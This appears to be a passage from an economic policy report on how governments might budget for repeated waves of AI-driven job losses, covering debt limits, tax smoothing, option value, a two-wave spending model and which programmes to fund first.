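In a 2020 study of up to two centuries of data, Paolo Mauro and Jing Zhou found that interest rates below the growth rate had been common but had done little to rule out default, because the cost of new borrowing often jumped just before one. Atif Mian, Ludwig Straub and Amir Sufi argued in 2022, as rates were starting to rise, that large deficits themselves push interest rates up, so a government that borrows heavily because rates are below growth can close that gap. The rise in G7 bond rates during 2026 makes it harder to assume that rates will stay below growth. Blanchard's logic still holds wherever they do, but a ministry planning for ten years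 of AI disruption can't count on that condition lasting.

Stress tests don't require the ministry to estimate a debt limit. The ministry runs the debt equation along several bad but plausible paths and works out what tax rises or spending cuts each would require. This suits AI disruption because nobody can attach probabilities to the waves, and it shows which assumption adds most to the debt. But a stress test can't show when lenders will stop lending, and it doesn't cover anything worse than the worst path the ministry chooses. A sensible ministry would base its main plan on stress tests, keep a wide margin because of the debt-limit estimates, and avoid relying on interest rates being below the growth rate.

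### Whether lenders or politicians set the limit

Countries that enter a financial crisis with little debt tend to spend more freely to fight it. Romer and Romer (2019), in *Fiscal Space and the Aftermath of Financial Crises*, studied 30 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 1980 to 2017. They used the organisation's twice-yearly reports to score each country's financial distress from 0 to 15. In 22 episodes the score reached 7 or more, roughly what other researchers call a systemic crisis.

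After a crisis scoring 7, output was on average just over 4 percent lower at its lowest point, although some of that gap reflects weak economies causing financial trouble. The losses were larger in countries with more debt. Governments with low debt ratios cut taxes and raised spending, while those with high ratios did the opposite.

Pressure from lenders does not seem to fully explain what the indebted governments did. Romer and Romer tested this by adding direct measures of access to credit, including interest rates, credit ratings, the price of insurance against default, and whether the country was in a bailout programme. The debt ratio lost only a little of its power to predict what governments did, when it should have lost most of it if lenders were the whole explanation.

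They also read the Economist Intelligence Unit's country reports for the four years after each crisis began. Spain and Italy tightened their budgets after 2008 because of trouble with lenders. Mexico in the 1990s, and Greece and Portugal after 2008, needed international bailouts, and the rescuers' views then shaped their budgets. Britain and Austria tightened mainly because their policymakers thought they should. In about half of the austerity cases, policymakers' ideas mattered more than access to credit.

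That split is hard to make cleanly. In a report written at the time, a minister who cuts spending early to reassure lenders will look much like one who cuts out of conviction. Countries with low debt may also have better-run governments in other respects. Still, the two kinds of evidence support the same conclusion and complicate the debt-limit method, because a country's record partly reflects choices that its politicians could have made differently.

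A government preparing for AI job losses therefore has a political limit on debt as well as a financial one, and may reach the political limit first. It can get agreement in advance on how far debt may rise during a wave and how it will come down afterwards. Without that agreement, a cabinet alarmed by a debt ratio of 110 percent might cut support in the second wave even though lenders were still willing to lend.

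Debt built up before a recession also matters. Romer and Romer cite research by Bernardini and Forni, who found that recessions with financial crises were unusually severe when they followed debt that was both unusually high and rising unusually fast. Government spending per person fell in those cases. A country that borrowed heavily for one wave could be in that position when the next arrives, particularly if the next comes with a recession.

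### How AI changes revenue and spending

Faster growth from AI should help the budget, and could help it a lot over thirty years. Dynan and colleagues start with projections from the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), in which federal debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. They then add AI's effect on productivity beyond the small gain the CBO already expects.

If AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth in the business sector, and everyone's income rises in proportion, debt is 39 points lower, at 136 percent of GDP. If all the extra income goes to the top fifth of households instead, debt is 49 points lower, because those households pay an average federal tax rate of 25.9 percent, compared with 20.6 percent for all households. In the most favourable case, AI adds a full point a year and the gains go to the top fifth as both wages and returns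 on capital. Debt would then be 94 points lower, at 81 percent of GDP, which is below today's level.

If the same fast growth goes entirely to owners of capital, the debt reduction drops back to 49 points, so doubling the extra growth would not lower the debt any further. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the government would collect only about 15 percent of that income in tax, after allowing for low rates on new investment, deferred capital gains and evasion.

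They call part of the 39-point improvement illusory. About 30 points come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy, 2 from extra revenue, and 7 from the combined effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt. Spending lags partly because, under current law, existing retirees' pensions rise with prices, not wages, and partly because the method lets discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year, fall from 6.1 percent of GDP to 4.5 percent. Discretionary spending pays for defence, education, transport and much else, and it has shown no tendency to shrink relative to GDP in recent decades. If all spending kept pace with the economy, only about 9 of the 39 points would remain.

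The figures also exclude any new government help for displaced workers. In the scenarios with job losses, Dynan and colleagues assume that extra work by others or extra investment makes up for the lost labour, so the job losses don't reduce GDP. They also leave out the higher cost of benefits for people without work. The gains from growth build slowly. With an extra half a percentage point of annual growth, GDP is about 5 percent higher after ten years and 16 percent higher after thirty, so a wave of job losses in the third year would come when the extra growth had produced very little money to pay for a response.

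European governments could fare worse because they tax wages much more heavily than capital. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the EU economy with average tax rates of 37.0 percent on labour income and 19.6 percent on capital income. At these rates, each percentage point of national income that shifts from wages to capital reduces tax revenue by about 0.17 percent of national income.

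In the main scenario, machines and software take over another 5 percent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 percent in public services. Output rises by 12 percent, but labour's share of income falls by about 4.5 percentage points. If public services expand as people demand more of them, the primary deficit grows by 0.87 percent of value added, or about 0.79 percent of GDP. Nearly all of this comes from lost tax on wages. A small part comes from labour-intensive services such as teaching and nursing, which become relatively more expensive because wages rise across the economy.

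If the government instead holds public services at their original quantity, the primary deficit shrinks by 1.54 percent of value added. Services could grow by 7.3 percent without changing the deficit, but meeting demand in full would require growth of 11.3 percent. The dispute over whether AI rescues European budgets is therefore largely about whether voters would accept a health service that improves more slowly than everything else they buy.

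Bastani and colleagues compare an economy before and after automation, with no timetable for the change, so their EU result is not a forecast. Everyone in the model has a job, so it leaves out unemployment and its costs, as well as interest on the debt. It also assumes that cash benefits, including pensions, grow in line with the economy. If governments tied those benefits to prices or wages instead, the saving would more than cover the larger deficit in every EU scenario.

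So in both the US and Europe, most of the budget relief depends on letting public services or benefits fall behind the rest of the economy. Parliaments have to make that decision, and it is hard to stick to while AI is making other people richer. A ministry shouldn't count the savings as fiscal space for later waves until its parliament has decided which spending will lag. Even if spending kept pace with the economy, the American estimates would still show some gain from AI growth, and a government could collect more by taxing capital at higher rates.

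### Interest may rise before revenue does

Growth from AI may also raise borrowing costs before it produces any tax revenue. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save now, and companies that expect high returns want to borrow and build. Both push interest rates up. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish, cited by Barhoumi and colleagues, argue that the expectation of rapid growth from AI could by itself raise real interest rates (rates after inflation). That would make it harder for a heavily indebted government to control its debt during the transition, even if growth eventually improved its finances.

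The evidence that this is happening is weak. In April 2026, Barhoumi and colleagues found little sign in real interest rates that investors expected extremely rapid growth soon. Bond rates have risen since then, but ordinary bond rates also rise with inflation and worries about public debt, so the increase doesn't show whether investors now expect such growth.

Suppose that in the worked example the factor is 1.01 for five years, because interest rates have risen and growth has not, and then returns to 1 when the growth arrives. Debt after ten years would be roughly 114 percent of GDP instead of 109. The added debt would be smaller at first for a government with long-term loans, because it pays the higher rate only on new borrowing and on old loans as it renews them.

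Higher interest rates offset part of the gain, even in the long run. Dynan and colleagues follow the CBO in assuming that interest rates rise by roughly as much as productivity growth. If rates stayed where they were, debt in their mildest scenario would be lower by a further 12 percent of GDP after thirty years. They note that AI might hold rates down by attracting foreign savings, or push them up by setting off a long boom in data centres and power stations.

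In *Before AI gains materialize, governments will have to deal*, Bove (2026) reports that the credit-rating agency Moody's also warns that governments will have to pay for power grids, digital infrastructure and retraining before productivity improves. Moody's adds that lost taxes on labour could equal or exceed the tax gains AI brings elsewhere. However, it cites IMF estimates that better digital tax collection could bring in up to 1.3 percent of GDP in countries where enforcement is weak.

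The table combines these factors in a small stress test. It shows the ratio of debt to GDP after ten years, starting from 100 percent. The last column adds the European model's deficit of 0.79 percent of GDP every year. This is deliberately harsh, because automation would take time to have its full effect on taxes.

| Factor $(1+r)/(1+g)$ | No waves | Three waves of 3 points | Three waves and a weaker tax base |
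|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90 | 99 | 106 |
| 1.00 | 100 | 109 | 117 |
| 1.01 | 110 | 120 | 128 |
| 1.02 | 122 | 132 | 141 |

The weaker tax base adds about as much debt as spending on the three waves, but it gets far less attention because no minister announces it. The loss of revenue also continues after the layoffs stop. A government that budgeted carefully for each wave but ignored this slow loss would leave about half of the added debt out of its plans.

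The table leaves out recessions, which make every row worse. A 3 percent fall in GDP by itself raises a debt ratio of 100 percent to about 103 percent, as much as a whole wave of support does. If AI layoffs arrive during a downturn, a ministry should count both the effect of lower GDP and the cost of support, then add the usual loss of tax revenue.

### Why the answer differs between governments

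The United States issues a reserve currency, which foreign governments and investors hold as savings, so demand for its debt stays strong. It also borrows in dollars, which it can create, so it can't run out of money to repay what it owes. It can still face higher interest rates, or inflation like that which followed the pandemic. Reserve status increases how much the country can borrow, but nobody knows by how much. Ghosh and colleagues counted the United States among the countries with limited room for more debt even in 2011, when it owed less than it does now. For this kind of government, the most useful stress test is probably one in which interest rates rise for several years while AI's gains go mostly to lightly taxed capital.

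A euro area country borrows in a currency it can't create by itself. The European Central Bank can buy its bonds, but the national government can't order it to. EU rules also limit deficits. Spain and Italy found after 2008 that lenders could force cuts during a deep recession. A euro area country with high debt therefore needs a wider margin than it would if judged by its debt ratio alone, and should arrange its borrowing before a wave, while lenders are calm.

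The threat to revenue also varies within the euro area. In Bastani and colleagues' figures, the gap between tax rates on labour and capital is about 7 percentage points in the Netherlands and Luxembourg but 29 in Slovakia. If services keep up with demand, automation widens the deficit more than three times as much in Slovakia and Greece as in the Netherlands and Luxembourg. A country like Slovakia could reduce this risk by narrowing the tax gap before AI shifts much income towards capital, although capital can move abroad to avoid a higher tax.

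The debt equation is hardly usable for an American state. Dynan and colleagues note that fiscal rules keep states' operating budgets close to balance and let them borrow mainly for investments such as roads and buildings. A state's fiscal space for a wave is therefore what it has saved, plus what it can raise in new taxes, cut elsewhere, or get from the federal government. If layoffs reduce a state's usual annual revenue of $20 billion by 5 percent, it has to find $1 billion in the same budget, just as more residents need help. States can borrow from the federal government to keep paying unemployment benefits, but must repay the loans.

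AI layoffs may be less concentrated in particular towns than the job losses from Chinese imports were. That would lower the risk of a downward spiral in any one place, but it would also mean many states could run short of money in the same year. A plan that relies on states to pay for the first months of a wave will fail in the states with the smallest savings unless federal money arrives automatically.

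A developing country that imports its AI has the least room in its budget. In *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026) model such an economy, based on Latin America, where about half of workers have informal jobs without legal protection or payroll taxes. If cheaper AI replaces formal workers, some move into informal work, and the tax base can shrink even though they still have jobs. If AI makes formal workers more useful, formal employment and output grow instead. The result depends on how easily companies can substitute AI for people, which nobody has measured well.

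Montes-Rojas and colleagues cite estimates from the International Labour Organization and the World Bank that only 2 to 5 percent of jobs in the region face a serious risk of automation, while 8 to 14 percent could become more productive. The fiscal risk is larger than those shares suggest, because the jobs most exposed to AI are disproportionately formal jobs, which generate tax revenue.

Some of the profits also go abroad. Barhoumi and colleagues expect the loss of labour taxes to be worst in countries that use AI without producing it. In the European model, if foreigners supply the extra capital that automation needs, the deficit grows even when the government keeps public services fixed. This is because the owners spend their income in another country and may pay tax on it there. A country that imports AI could try to tax sales of AI services to its residents, which would be easier than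 taxing a foreign company's profits.

Borrowing is also riskier for these countries. In the model by Montes-Rojas and colleagues, lenders charge higher interest rates as a country's foreign debt rises. Many developing countries also owe part of their debt in dollars. If a government's debt is 60 percent of GDP, half of it in dollars, and its currency loses a fifth of its value, the debt ratio jumps by 7.5 percentage points, as much as two and a half waves cost in the worked example. Such a government may have to treat a debt ratio of 60 percent as seriously as the United States treats one of 120 percent, and may need to arrange grants or cheap loans before a wave begins.

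## Deciding how much to spend now and how much to hold back

Once a finance ministry has a rough idea of how much it can safely borrow, it has to decide how much of that to spend on the first wave of AI job losses. This choice often depends less on the chance of a second wave than on whether early support only replaces lost income or also reduces what the government will have to pay later.

### Borrowing for costs that will pass

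Barro (1979), in *On the Determination of the Public Debt*, worked out when a government should borrow and when it should tax. Taxes cost the economy more than the money they raise, because collecting them takes work and people change their behaviour to avoid them. In Barro's model this extra cost in a given year is $\tau f(\tau/Y)$, where $\tau$ is tax revenue, $Y$ is national income, and the cost rises faster than revenue does. Raising the tax rate from 30 to 31 percent therefore does more damage than raising it from 20 to 21. A government minimises the total damage over time by keeping the tax rate $\tau/Y$ the same every year and borrowing when spending is temporarily high, which economists call tax smoothing.

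Spreading the tax cost of a modest wave over several years helps only a little. Suppose the damage from taxes is proportional to the square of the tax rate, the rate is 30 percent, and a wave costs 3 percent of GDP. Raising the rate to 33 percent for one year adds 189 units of damage ($33^2 - 30^2$). Borrowing the money and keeping the rate at 30.3 percent for ten years adds 181 units, or 4 percent less, ignoring interest. For a war that costs 10 percent of GDP, the one-year tax increase adds 700 units and the ten-year increase adds 610, or 13 percent less. Britain financed its wars with deficits from the late 1600s through the First World War, as Barro notes in *Notes on Optimal Debt Management* (1999).

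How much to borrow depends on how long the extra spending lasts. With an interest rate of 5 percent and growth of 3.5 percent, a government following Barro's formula would borrow 97 percent of the first year's extra cost if the cost lasts two years, and 93 percent if it lasts five. The share drops to about 65 percent for a cost that lasts thirty years and to zero for a permanent one. A government facing a lasting fall in employment should therefore raise taxes straight away.

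Barro also argues that a government should tax more now if it expects spending to rise relative to income for a long time. Suppose a wave of job disruption costs the government 3 percent of GDP every third year indefinitely. If we ignore interest and growth, the government would permanently raise taxes by 1 percent of GDP, borrow 2 percent in each wave year, and repay 1 percent in each of the two years in between.

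Barro tested the theory on American debt from the First World War onwards and found that it broadly fit, although governments borrowed more in downturns than he predicted. The model treats future spending as known, which is a serious limitation for a ministry planning for AI. It also has no mechanism for bringing the debt ratio back down after a run of bad surprises. Barro expected the risk of default to limit the ratio eventually, but did not work out at what level.

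### Saving when insurance isn't available

People who can't insure their income keep savings instead. *Optimal Taxation without State-Contingent Debt* (Aiyagari, Marcet and colleagues, 2002) applies that reasoning to governments. It compares public debt that works like insurance, because the government owes lenders less when a war breaks out, with ordinary debt, which the government has to repay in full whatever happens. With only ordinary debt, the model government runs surpluses in peacetime and lends the money out. When a war comes, it both borrows and raises taxes considerably.

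In one version of the model, the government saves until it owns a "war chest" so large that the interest pays for everything and it can abolish taxes. This takes about 200 periods in the model's example. A government would need a fund worth 150 percent of GDP to pay for support costing 3 percent of GDP every year, if its investment returns exceeded growth by 2 percentage points. If a rule limits how much the government can own, it never saves enough to abolish taxes, and taxes and debt drift up and down with each surprise, much as they do in Barro's theory.

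The lack of insurance hurts households much more when spending shocks last longer. When shocks are brief and unrelated from year to year, the harm is equivalent to losing only 0.0092 percent of household consumption, because the government can cope almost as well by borrowing and repaying. When the shocks are wars that raise public spending by about 40 percent and last ten years on average, the loss is 0.96 percent, roughly a hundred times as much. Savings could therefore help a government cope quite well with a two-year wave of job losses, but they would be a poor substitute for new revenue if the displacement lasted a decade.

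Jiang, Sargent and colleagues (2024) show that Barro's constant tax rate is still the best policy in a risky world if the government can trade a security that offsets the risk to its budget. A finance ministry has no comparable security for AI layoffs, so it must save and keep its debt well below the limit.

All of this research takes public spending as given and looks for the best way to finance it. It helps a ministry decide how to pay for support, but not how much support to give the first group of workers.

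### What a government gains by waiting

If a decision is hard to reverse, there can be a benefit to delaying it until more is known. This benefit is called option value. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a working paper that he published as a journal article in 1983, derived a rule for companies deciding whether to build something they can't unbuild. Bernanke later chaired the US Federal Reserve. Under his rule, a company should commit only if

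$$\text{cost of delay} > \text{chance of finding out it was a mistake} \times \text{size of that mistake}.$$

Suppose a government is considering spending 10 billion on training centres for call-centre workers. There is a one-in-four chance that it will learn from next year's data that these were the wrong workers to train, and that 6 billion would be wasted. Waiting a year therefore saves an expected 1.5 billion. If a year without training costs more than that, the government should build now. Waiting is valuable only because the news might be bad, since good news would confirm the decision to build.

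*The New Option View of Investment* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1995) explains why companies can invest too soon when they use the traditional test, which approves any project whose expected benefits exceed its costs. A company that invests gives up the chance to decide later, and it should count the value of that chance as a cost of the investment.

Bernanke adds that uncertainty is a reason to wait only if it will shrink soon. Waiting may help a government decide whom to train, because a year of payroll records can show which occupations are losing jobs. But there is little point in waiting to find out whether another wave will arrive in five years, since those records can't show that.

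The gain from waiting also depends on how much is already known. Bernanke pictures an investor's beliefs as an urn of white and black marbles, in which each new observation adds a marble. If two of four marbles are white, one more white marble raises the estimated share from 50 to 60 percent. If 20 of 40 are white, one more raises it to only about 51 percent. Governments have little evidence so far about AI job losses, so the first clear evidence could change their plans a great deal.

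When an investor can spend any amount, Bernanke's rule is to keep investing until the gain from waiting on the last unit equals the cost of delaying it. This usually favours spending something now, because an investor is least likely to regret the first units. A government that waits can also make others wait. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, a 1990 paper by Pindyck, argues that stability and credibility may do more to encourage investment than tax incentives. For example, a college won't hire ten instructors for a programme that parliament may cancel next year.

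These ideas are harder to apply to job losses because delay can be irreversible too. A government can close a training centre at a loss, but if it waits to help a 58-year-old who has lost her job, she may stop looking for work, and later spending can't give her back those years.

### Two waves and six points of GDP

A small example shows how much to hold back. A government has 6 points of GDP to spend. The first wave of displaced workers needs 4 points, and a second wave, which comes with probability $p$, would also need 4. Harm is the square of unmet need, so a shortfall of 2 points is four times as bad as a shortfall of 1.

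If the government pays $x$ in the first wave, it has $6 - x$ left and the second wave goes short by $4 - (6 - x) = x - 2$. Expected harm is

$$(4 - x)^2 + p(x - 2)^2,$$

and the payment that makes this as small as possible is

$$x = \frac{4 + 2p}{1 + p}.$$

The government should pay the full 4 if there will be no second wave, and 3 each time if a second wave is certain. If a second wave has a 50% chance, the best first payment is 3.33, which gives an expected harm of 1.33. Paying the full 4 would give an expected harm of 2, which is 50% higher.

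The result depends on large shortfalls doing disproportionately more harm than small ones. If harm rose in proportion to unmet need, the government should pay the first wave in full unless a later wave were certain, because a certain need would outweigh a possible one. Squaring the shortfall seems reasonable for income support, since a family can usually absorb a small cut but may lose its home after a large one.

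The example can also include option value. Suppose the government pays 3 points now and decides on the fourth only after learning whether a second wave is coming. At even odds, expected harm falls from 1.33 to 1 if paying late does no damage. If paying late does do damage, waiting is still worthwhile as long as the delay is less than two-thirds as harmful as never paying the fourth point. That may well be true for a long training course, but it's unlikely to be true for help with rent.

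So far, the example has assumed that early spending only reduces the money left for the second wave. Now suppose each point the government spends early also cuts the second wave's need by half a point. If the government spends the full 4 on the first wave, the second wave's need falls to 2, which is the amount left. All needs are then met whatever the probability, so the best first payment is again 4.

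More generally, if each early point saves $s$ points later, the best first payment is

$$x = \frac{4 + 2p(1 - s)}{1 + p(1 - s)^2}$$

for values of $s$ up to one half.

| Points saved later by each point spent early | No second wave | Even odds | Certain second wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3.33 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Holding money back makes sense when spending only compensates people for their losses, but much less sense when it prevents later harm. Early spending can also make the next wave more expensive, for instance if long-lasting benefits without help finding work keep people unemployed. If each point spent early added a quarter of a point to the need in the second wave, the best first payment at even odds would be only 2.95. A ministry therefore needs some idea of what early spending prevents.

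### How much early support can prevent

Job loss does lasting damage. In a 1993 study of workers in Pennsylvania, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving employees who left struggling firms had long-term earnings losses averaging 25 percent a year. In 2011, Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated that American men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs lost 1.4 years' worth of earnings over the long run if national unemployment was below 6 percent at the time, but 2.8 years' worth if it was above 8 percent. That difference fits Levy Yeyati's argument that a layoff does more harm when many people are competing for new jobs.

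Technology seems to make the losses worse. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate by Carter Braxton and Bledi Taska that technological change accounts for nearly half of the average fall in earnings after a job loss. People who lack the skills for new jobs in their old occupation often move to a lower-paid one. In 2026, Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels also found that workers displaced by technology had larger long-term losses than other people who lost jobs.

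The evidence on health is less consistent. In American areas more exposed to the North American Free Trade Agreement, mortality was higher for the following 15 years, especially among working-age men. In Austria, plant closures led to more spending on antidepressants and more men's hospital stays for mental health, but the effects were small and total health spending barely changed. Austria's safety net may partly explain the difference, though the two studies measure different outcomes.

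Some earnings losses fade on their own. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that Canadians who graduated in a typical recession earned about 9 percent less at first, but the gap halved within five years and disappeared after about ten. Ten years is a long time to be underpaid, but the finding suggests that young people who can't get a first job may recover better than older workers who lose a long-held one.

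Early spending helps with the second wave only if it reduces the damage from job loss and the government receives the savings before that wave arrives. Suppose training costs 10,000 per person and raises earnings by 4,000 a year, and the government gets 30 percent of the gain back through taxes and lower benefits. After three years it has recovered 3,600, or 36 percent of the cost. If the second wave arrives after one year, the government has recovered only 12 percent by then.

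It also matters whether the waves hit the same people. If AI displaces call-centre workers first and lawyers later, retraining the call-centre workers helps the lawyers only indirectly, by leaving fewer people looking for work and more people paying tax. Prevention would be worth more if many workers displaced in the first wave moved into jobs that the second wave eliminated, and their training had prepared them to move again.

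A saving of half a point for each point spent therefore looks optimistic for most support. Plain income support may save very little, while training that quickly leads to a job could save more. In Hyman's study of workers displaced by trade, which is the best American evidence, gains in yearly earnings faded within a decade. A figure such as a quarter of a point is easier to defend, although nobody has measured the saving for repeated waves.

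The China shock is a useful test because the government responded late. The main losses of manufacturing jobs came between 2000 and 2007, but David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson did not publish *The China Syndrome*, their best-known study of the damage, until 2013. Dynan and colleagues observe that much of the policy discussion came after many of the economic and social consequences were deeply entrenched.

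The United States already had a programme for such workers, Trade Adjustment Assistance, which dates from 1962 and offered training, longer unemployment benefits for people in training, and eventually wage insurance for workers aged 50 and over. Yet Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that in the areas hit hardest, disability and medical payments grew far more than payments from this programme. The government still paid, mostly through programmes that were not meant to get people back to work. This supports the argument for prevention, but it doesn't show how much a larger programme in 2002 would have saved.

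### Wait, start small or spend heavily

A good argument for waiting before creating AI programmes is that governments may target the wrong workers. A decade ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that nobody should train as a radiologist any more. Martha Gimbel points out in The Argument that radiology jobs are now more popular than ever, so special subsidies for radiologists would have gone to a group that didn't need them. She also suspects that something other than advanced AI reduced young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs, because the decline began immediately after ChatGPT came out, before companies had worked out how to use it.

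Gimbel wants the government to repair unemployment insurance, which doesn't require anyone to predict which jobs AI will take. During the pandemic some people waited months for their benefits, so those repairs have to start before a wave of job losses does.

Waiting for clear evidence can also make a government act too late, since collecting data and then agreeing on a law take time. Dynan and colleagues warn that if most of the gains from AI go to a small group of capital owners, then by the time the evidence is conclusive, that group may be powerful enough to block some responses, such as higher taxes on capital.

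One proposal is to start with small programmes that can grow. A government might bring back a modernised version of Trade Adjustment Assistance on a limited scale, or begin buying a modest number of shares through a public investment fund so that the public receives some of the income from capital. It could expand either programme if the disruption proved severe, or set triggers in advance to expand it automatically. Even if AI did little damage, the cost might not be large, because trade and other technologies will keep displacing workers who need the same help.

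Suppose keeping a small programme running costs 0.05 percent of GDP a year, and having it ready would avoid losses worth 0.5 percent of GDP if a wave came. The programme pays for itself if the chance of a wave is more than 10 percent a year. If readiness avoided losses of only 0.1 percent of GDP, the chance would have to exceed 50 percent.

Trade Adjustment Assistance shows how this approach can fail. The programme was running throughout the China shock but never grew enough to match the job losses. Its authorisation later lapsed, and workers who lost their jobs after June 2022 can't join. A small programme is useful as preparation only if it survives the years with little disruption and has the staff and legal authority to expand.

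Supporters of early, heavy spending think the greater danger is doing too little. Reuters' *Policy bazooka could fend off jobless AI world* (2026) argues that governments already know how to deal with a collapse in demand. During the pandemic, Western governments injected stimulus worth more than 6 percent of GDP, and output and employment recovered quickly. The column mainly warns that governments will now act too slowly, because the inflation after 2022 turned officials and voters against large deficits. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation caused by artificial intelligence* (2026) likewise argues that uncertainty about the pace and size of job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers today.

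The best economic argument for heavy spending, from Brad DeLong and Lawrence Summers's 2012 paper *Fiscal Policy in a Depressed Economy*, is that spending in a deep slump can pay for itself if the slump would otherwise leave the economy permanently smaller. Suppose spending an extra 1% of GDP raises output by 1% of GDP that year, and the government collects a third of that in tax, so debt rises by only 0.67% of GDP. Suppose also that preventing this loss of output keeps future GDP 0.05% higher. The government then gains revenue of about 0.017% of GDP every year, which covers the cost of the added debt if the interest rate exceeds the growth rate by less than 2.5 percentage points.

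This argument holds only if the economy is short of demand and the central bank doesn't raise interest rates to offset the spending. In Dynan and colleagues' scenario of permanent job losses, demand might fall short even outside recessions, because income moves to wealthy households that save much of it. But a wave of AI job disruption could also arrive while the economy is booming. Extra spending would then push up prices or interest rates, and it wouldn't bring back an occupation that AI had replaced.

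How much a government should spend now depends on whether a wave has begun. Labour market data in late 2026 don't show one, so a government has good reason to repair unemployment insurance and run small programmes, and little reason to commit several percent of GDP. If mass layoffs started in a weak economy, a country with low debt should meet most of the need immediately. A country close to its debt limit would face a harder choice, because losing access to credit could end support for both this wave and the next.

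### Choosing without reliable odds

No ministry can know the probability $p$ in the two-wave example, but a wrong guess does limited damage. Suppose the government believes $p$ is 0.5 and pays 3.33 points. If the true probability is 0.2, expected harm is 0.80, compared with 0.67 under the best possible payment. If it is 0.8, expected harm is 1.87 instead of 1.78.

Other mistakes do more harm. If the government spends 4 points early because it believes this prevents half a point of later need, but it prevents none, expected harm at even odds is 2 instead of 1.33. The size of the second wave matters even more. If that wave would need 8 points instead of 4, the best first payment at even odds drops from 3.33 to 2. A ministry would therefore gain more from estimating the second wave's size, instead of assuming it will match the first, than from refining its estimate of the odds.

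Robust choice is an alternative to picking probabilities. A government looks for a plan that works tolerably well in many possible futures, even if it isn't the best plan in any of them. The simplest method is to prepare for the worst case. In the original example, the ministry would assume the second wave will come and pay 3 points each time. This method is weak because the answer depends on how bad a future the ministry is willing to imagine. If it adds a third wave of the same size, the payment falls to 2 points. With ten waves it falls to 0.6, and people already out of work would get very little because the ministry is saving for waves that may never come.

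Another method limits the maximum regret, where regret is the extra harm compared with what the government would have chosen if it had known the future. If the government first pays $x$ points and no second wave comes, its regret is $(4 - x)^2$. If the second wave does come, its regret is $2(x - 3)^2$. A first payment of about 3.41 points makes regret 0.34 in both cases, and any other payment has a higher maximum. The same payment also keeps regret to 0.34 if the ministry doesn't know whether early spending saves half a point later or nothing. Regret also depends on which futures are on the list, but one very bad future doesn't automatically dominate the choice, because regret counts only the harm that a better decision would have avoided.

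For a real budget, a ministry can use robust decision making, a method developed by Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the research organisation RAND. The ministry tests each plan against thousands of combinations of assumptions about waves, interest rates and prevention, then looks for the conditions under which the plan fails. For example, a first payment of 3.4 points leaves 2.6 points for later, which covers about two-thirds of a second wave that needs 4 points but only a third of one that needs 8. If very large second waves are the main cause of failure, the ministry could arrange in advance to borrow more if one occurs, rather than cut support for everyone in the first wave.

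## Choosing which programmes come first

After a government sets its budget for a wave of AI job losses, it has to choose which programmes to fund. Some take years to build, some are almost impossible to end, and only a few make the next wave cost less.

### Four tests

A ministry can rank programmes by how long they take to set up, how easily they end, whether they prevent later need, and whether they still make sense if jobs don't return. A programme that needs two years of preparation is little use in a fast wave unless the government built it beforehand. A benefit that stops when its recipient finds work needs no vote to end it, while closing an agency with its own staff and buildings usually takes a political fight. Whether a programme prevents later need affects how much is worth spending early, as in the two-wave example. The last test matters because a government will often have to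 choose before it knows whether the job losses are temporary.

| Programme | Time to set up | Ease of ending | Prevents later need | If jobs don't return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment systems and spare training places | One to three years | Easy to cut, often too soon | Indirectly, by making other help prompt | Still needed |
| Unemployment benefits | Already running in most rich countries | Each claim ends by itself | A little | Claims end before the need does |
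| Job-search help | Months | Easy | A little, at low cost | Little use without vacancies |
| Wage insurance | About a year | Each claim ends within a few years | Yes, if there are jobs to take | Helps only those who find work |
| Retraining | A year or more for new courses | Easy once students finish | Yes, for some workers | Useful only if other occupations are hiring |
| Public jobs | A year or more | Hard | Somewhat | Yes |
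| Permanent income support | Years | Very hard | Prevents poverty, not joblessness | Yes |

The set-up times are rough judgements and will vary by country. The rows are in the order the money would be spent, but parliament can pass the laws much earlier. For example, it could legislate for wage insurance years before anyone claims it.

### Before a wave: working payments and spare places

Computer systems and clear rules cost very little compared with the benefits they deliver. In 2021 the US Congress set aside $2 billion to modernise unemployment insurance, less than 0.01% of that year's GDP, and later took half of it back.

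Equitable Growth cites a government finding from 2022 that almost 75 percent of potentially eligible unemployed Americans did not apply for unemployment benefits, partly because the rules are confusing and the application is complicated. Contractors and the self-employed usually can't claim at all, because states fund the system through payroll taxes on traditional employers. To include them, a state has to start recording their earnings before they lose work, because it needs that history to base benefits on.

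Spare training places can raise adjustment capacity, but they cost more to maintain. A government could pay colleges a modest annual fee to keep instructors under contract and course plans approved, then pay full fees only when students enrol. The money could come from the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026), a bill from Senator Mark Warner. It would create a temporary fund for workers, employers and training systems, financed through a mechanism tied to AI infrastructure instead of a tax on AI use. If the charge fell mainly on new data centres, revenue would arrive early in a boom but disappear if investment collapsed, which could itself start a wave of job disruption.

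Some preparation needs hardly any public money. *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income* (Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger, 2025) suggests that countries with high household savings let people withdraw perhaps a third of their savings early, but only after the government declares a significant, prolonged unemployment event. This would help a 45-year-old with a large pension pot but not someone who has saved little. It could also leave the government supporting poorer pensioners twenty years later.

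### During a wave: benefits and help finding work

Unemployment benefits come first once layoffs begin because they already exist and grow with the number of claims. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) uses an average American payment of about $5,000 a quarter. If AI displaced 4.5 percent of a workforce of 170 million in a year and each person claimed for two quarters, benefits would cost about $77 billion, or roughly a quarter of one percent of GDP. Paying for a full year would double the cost.

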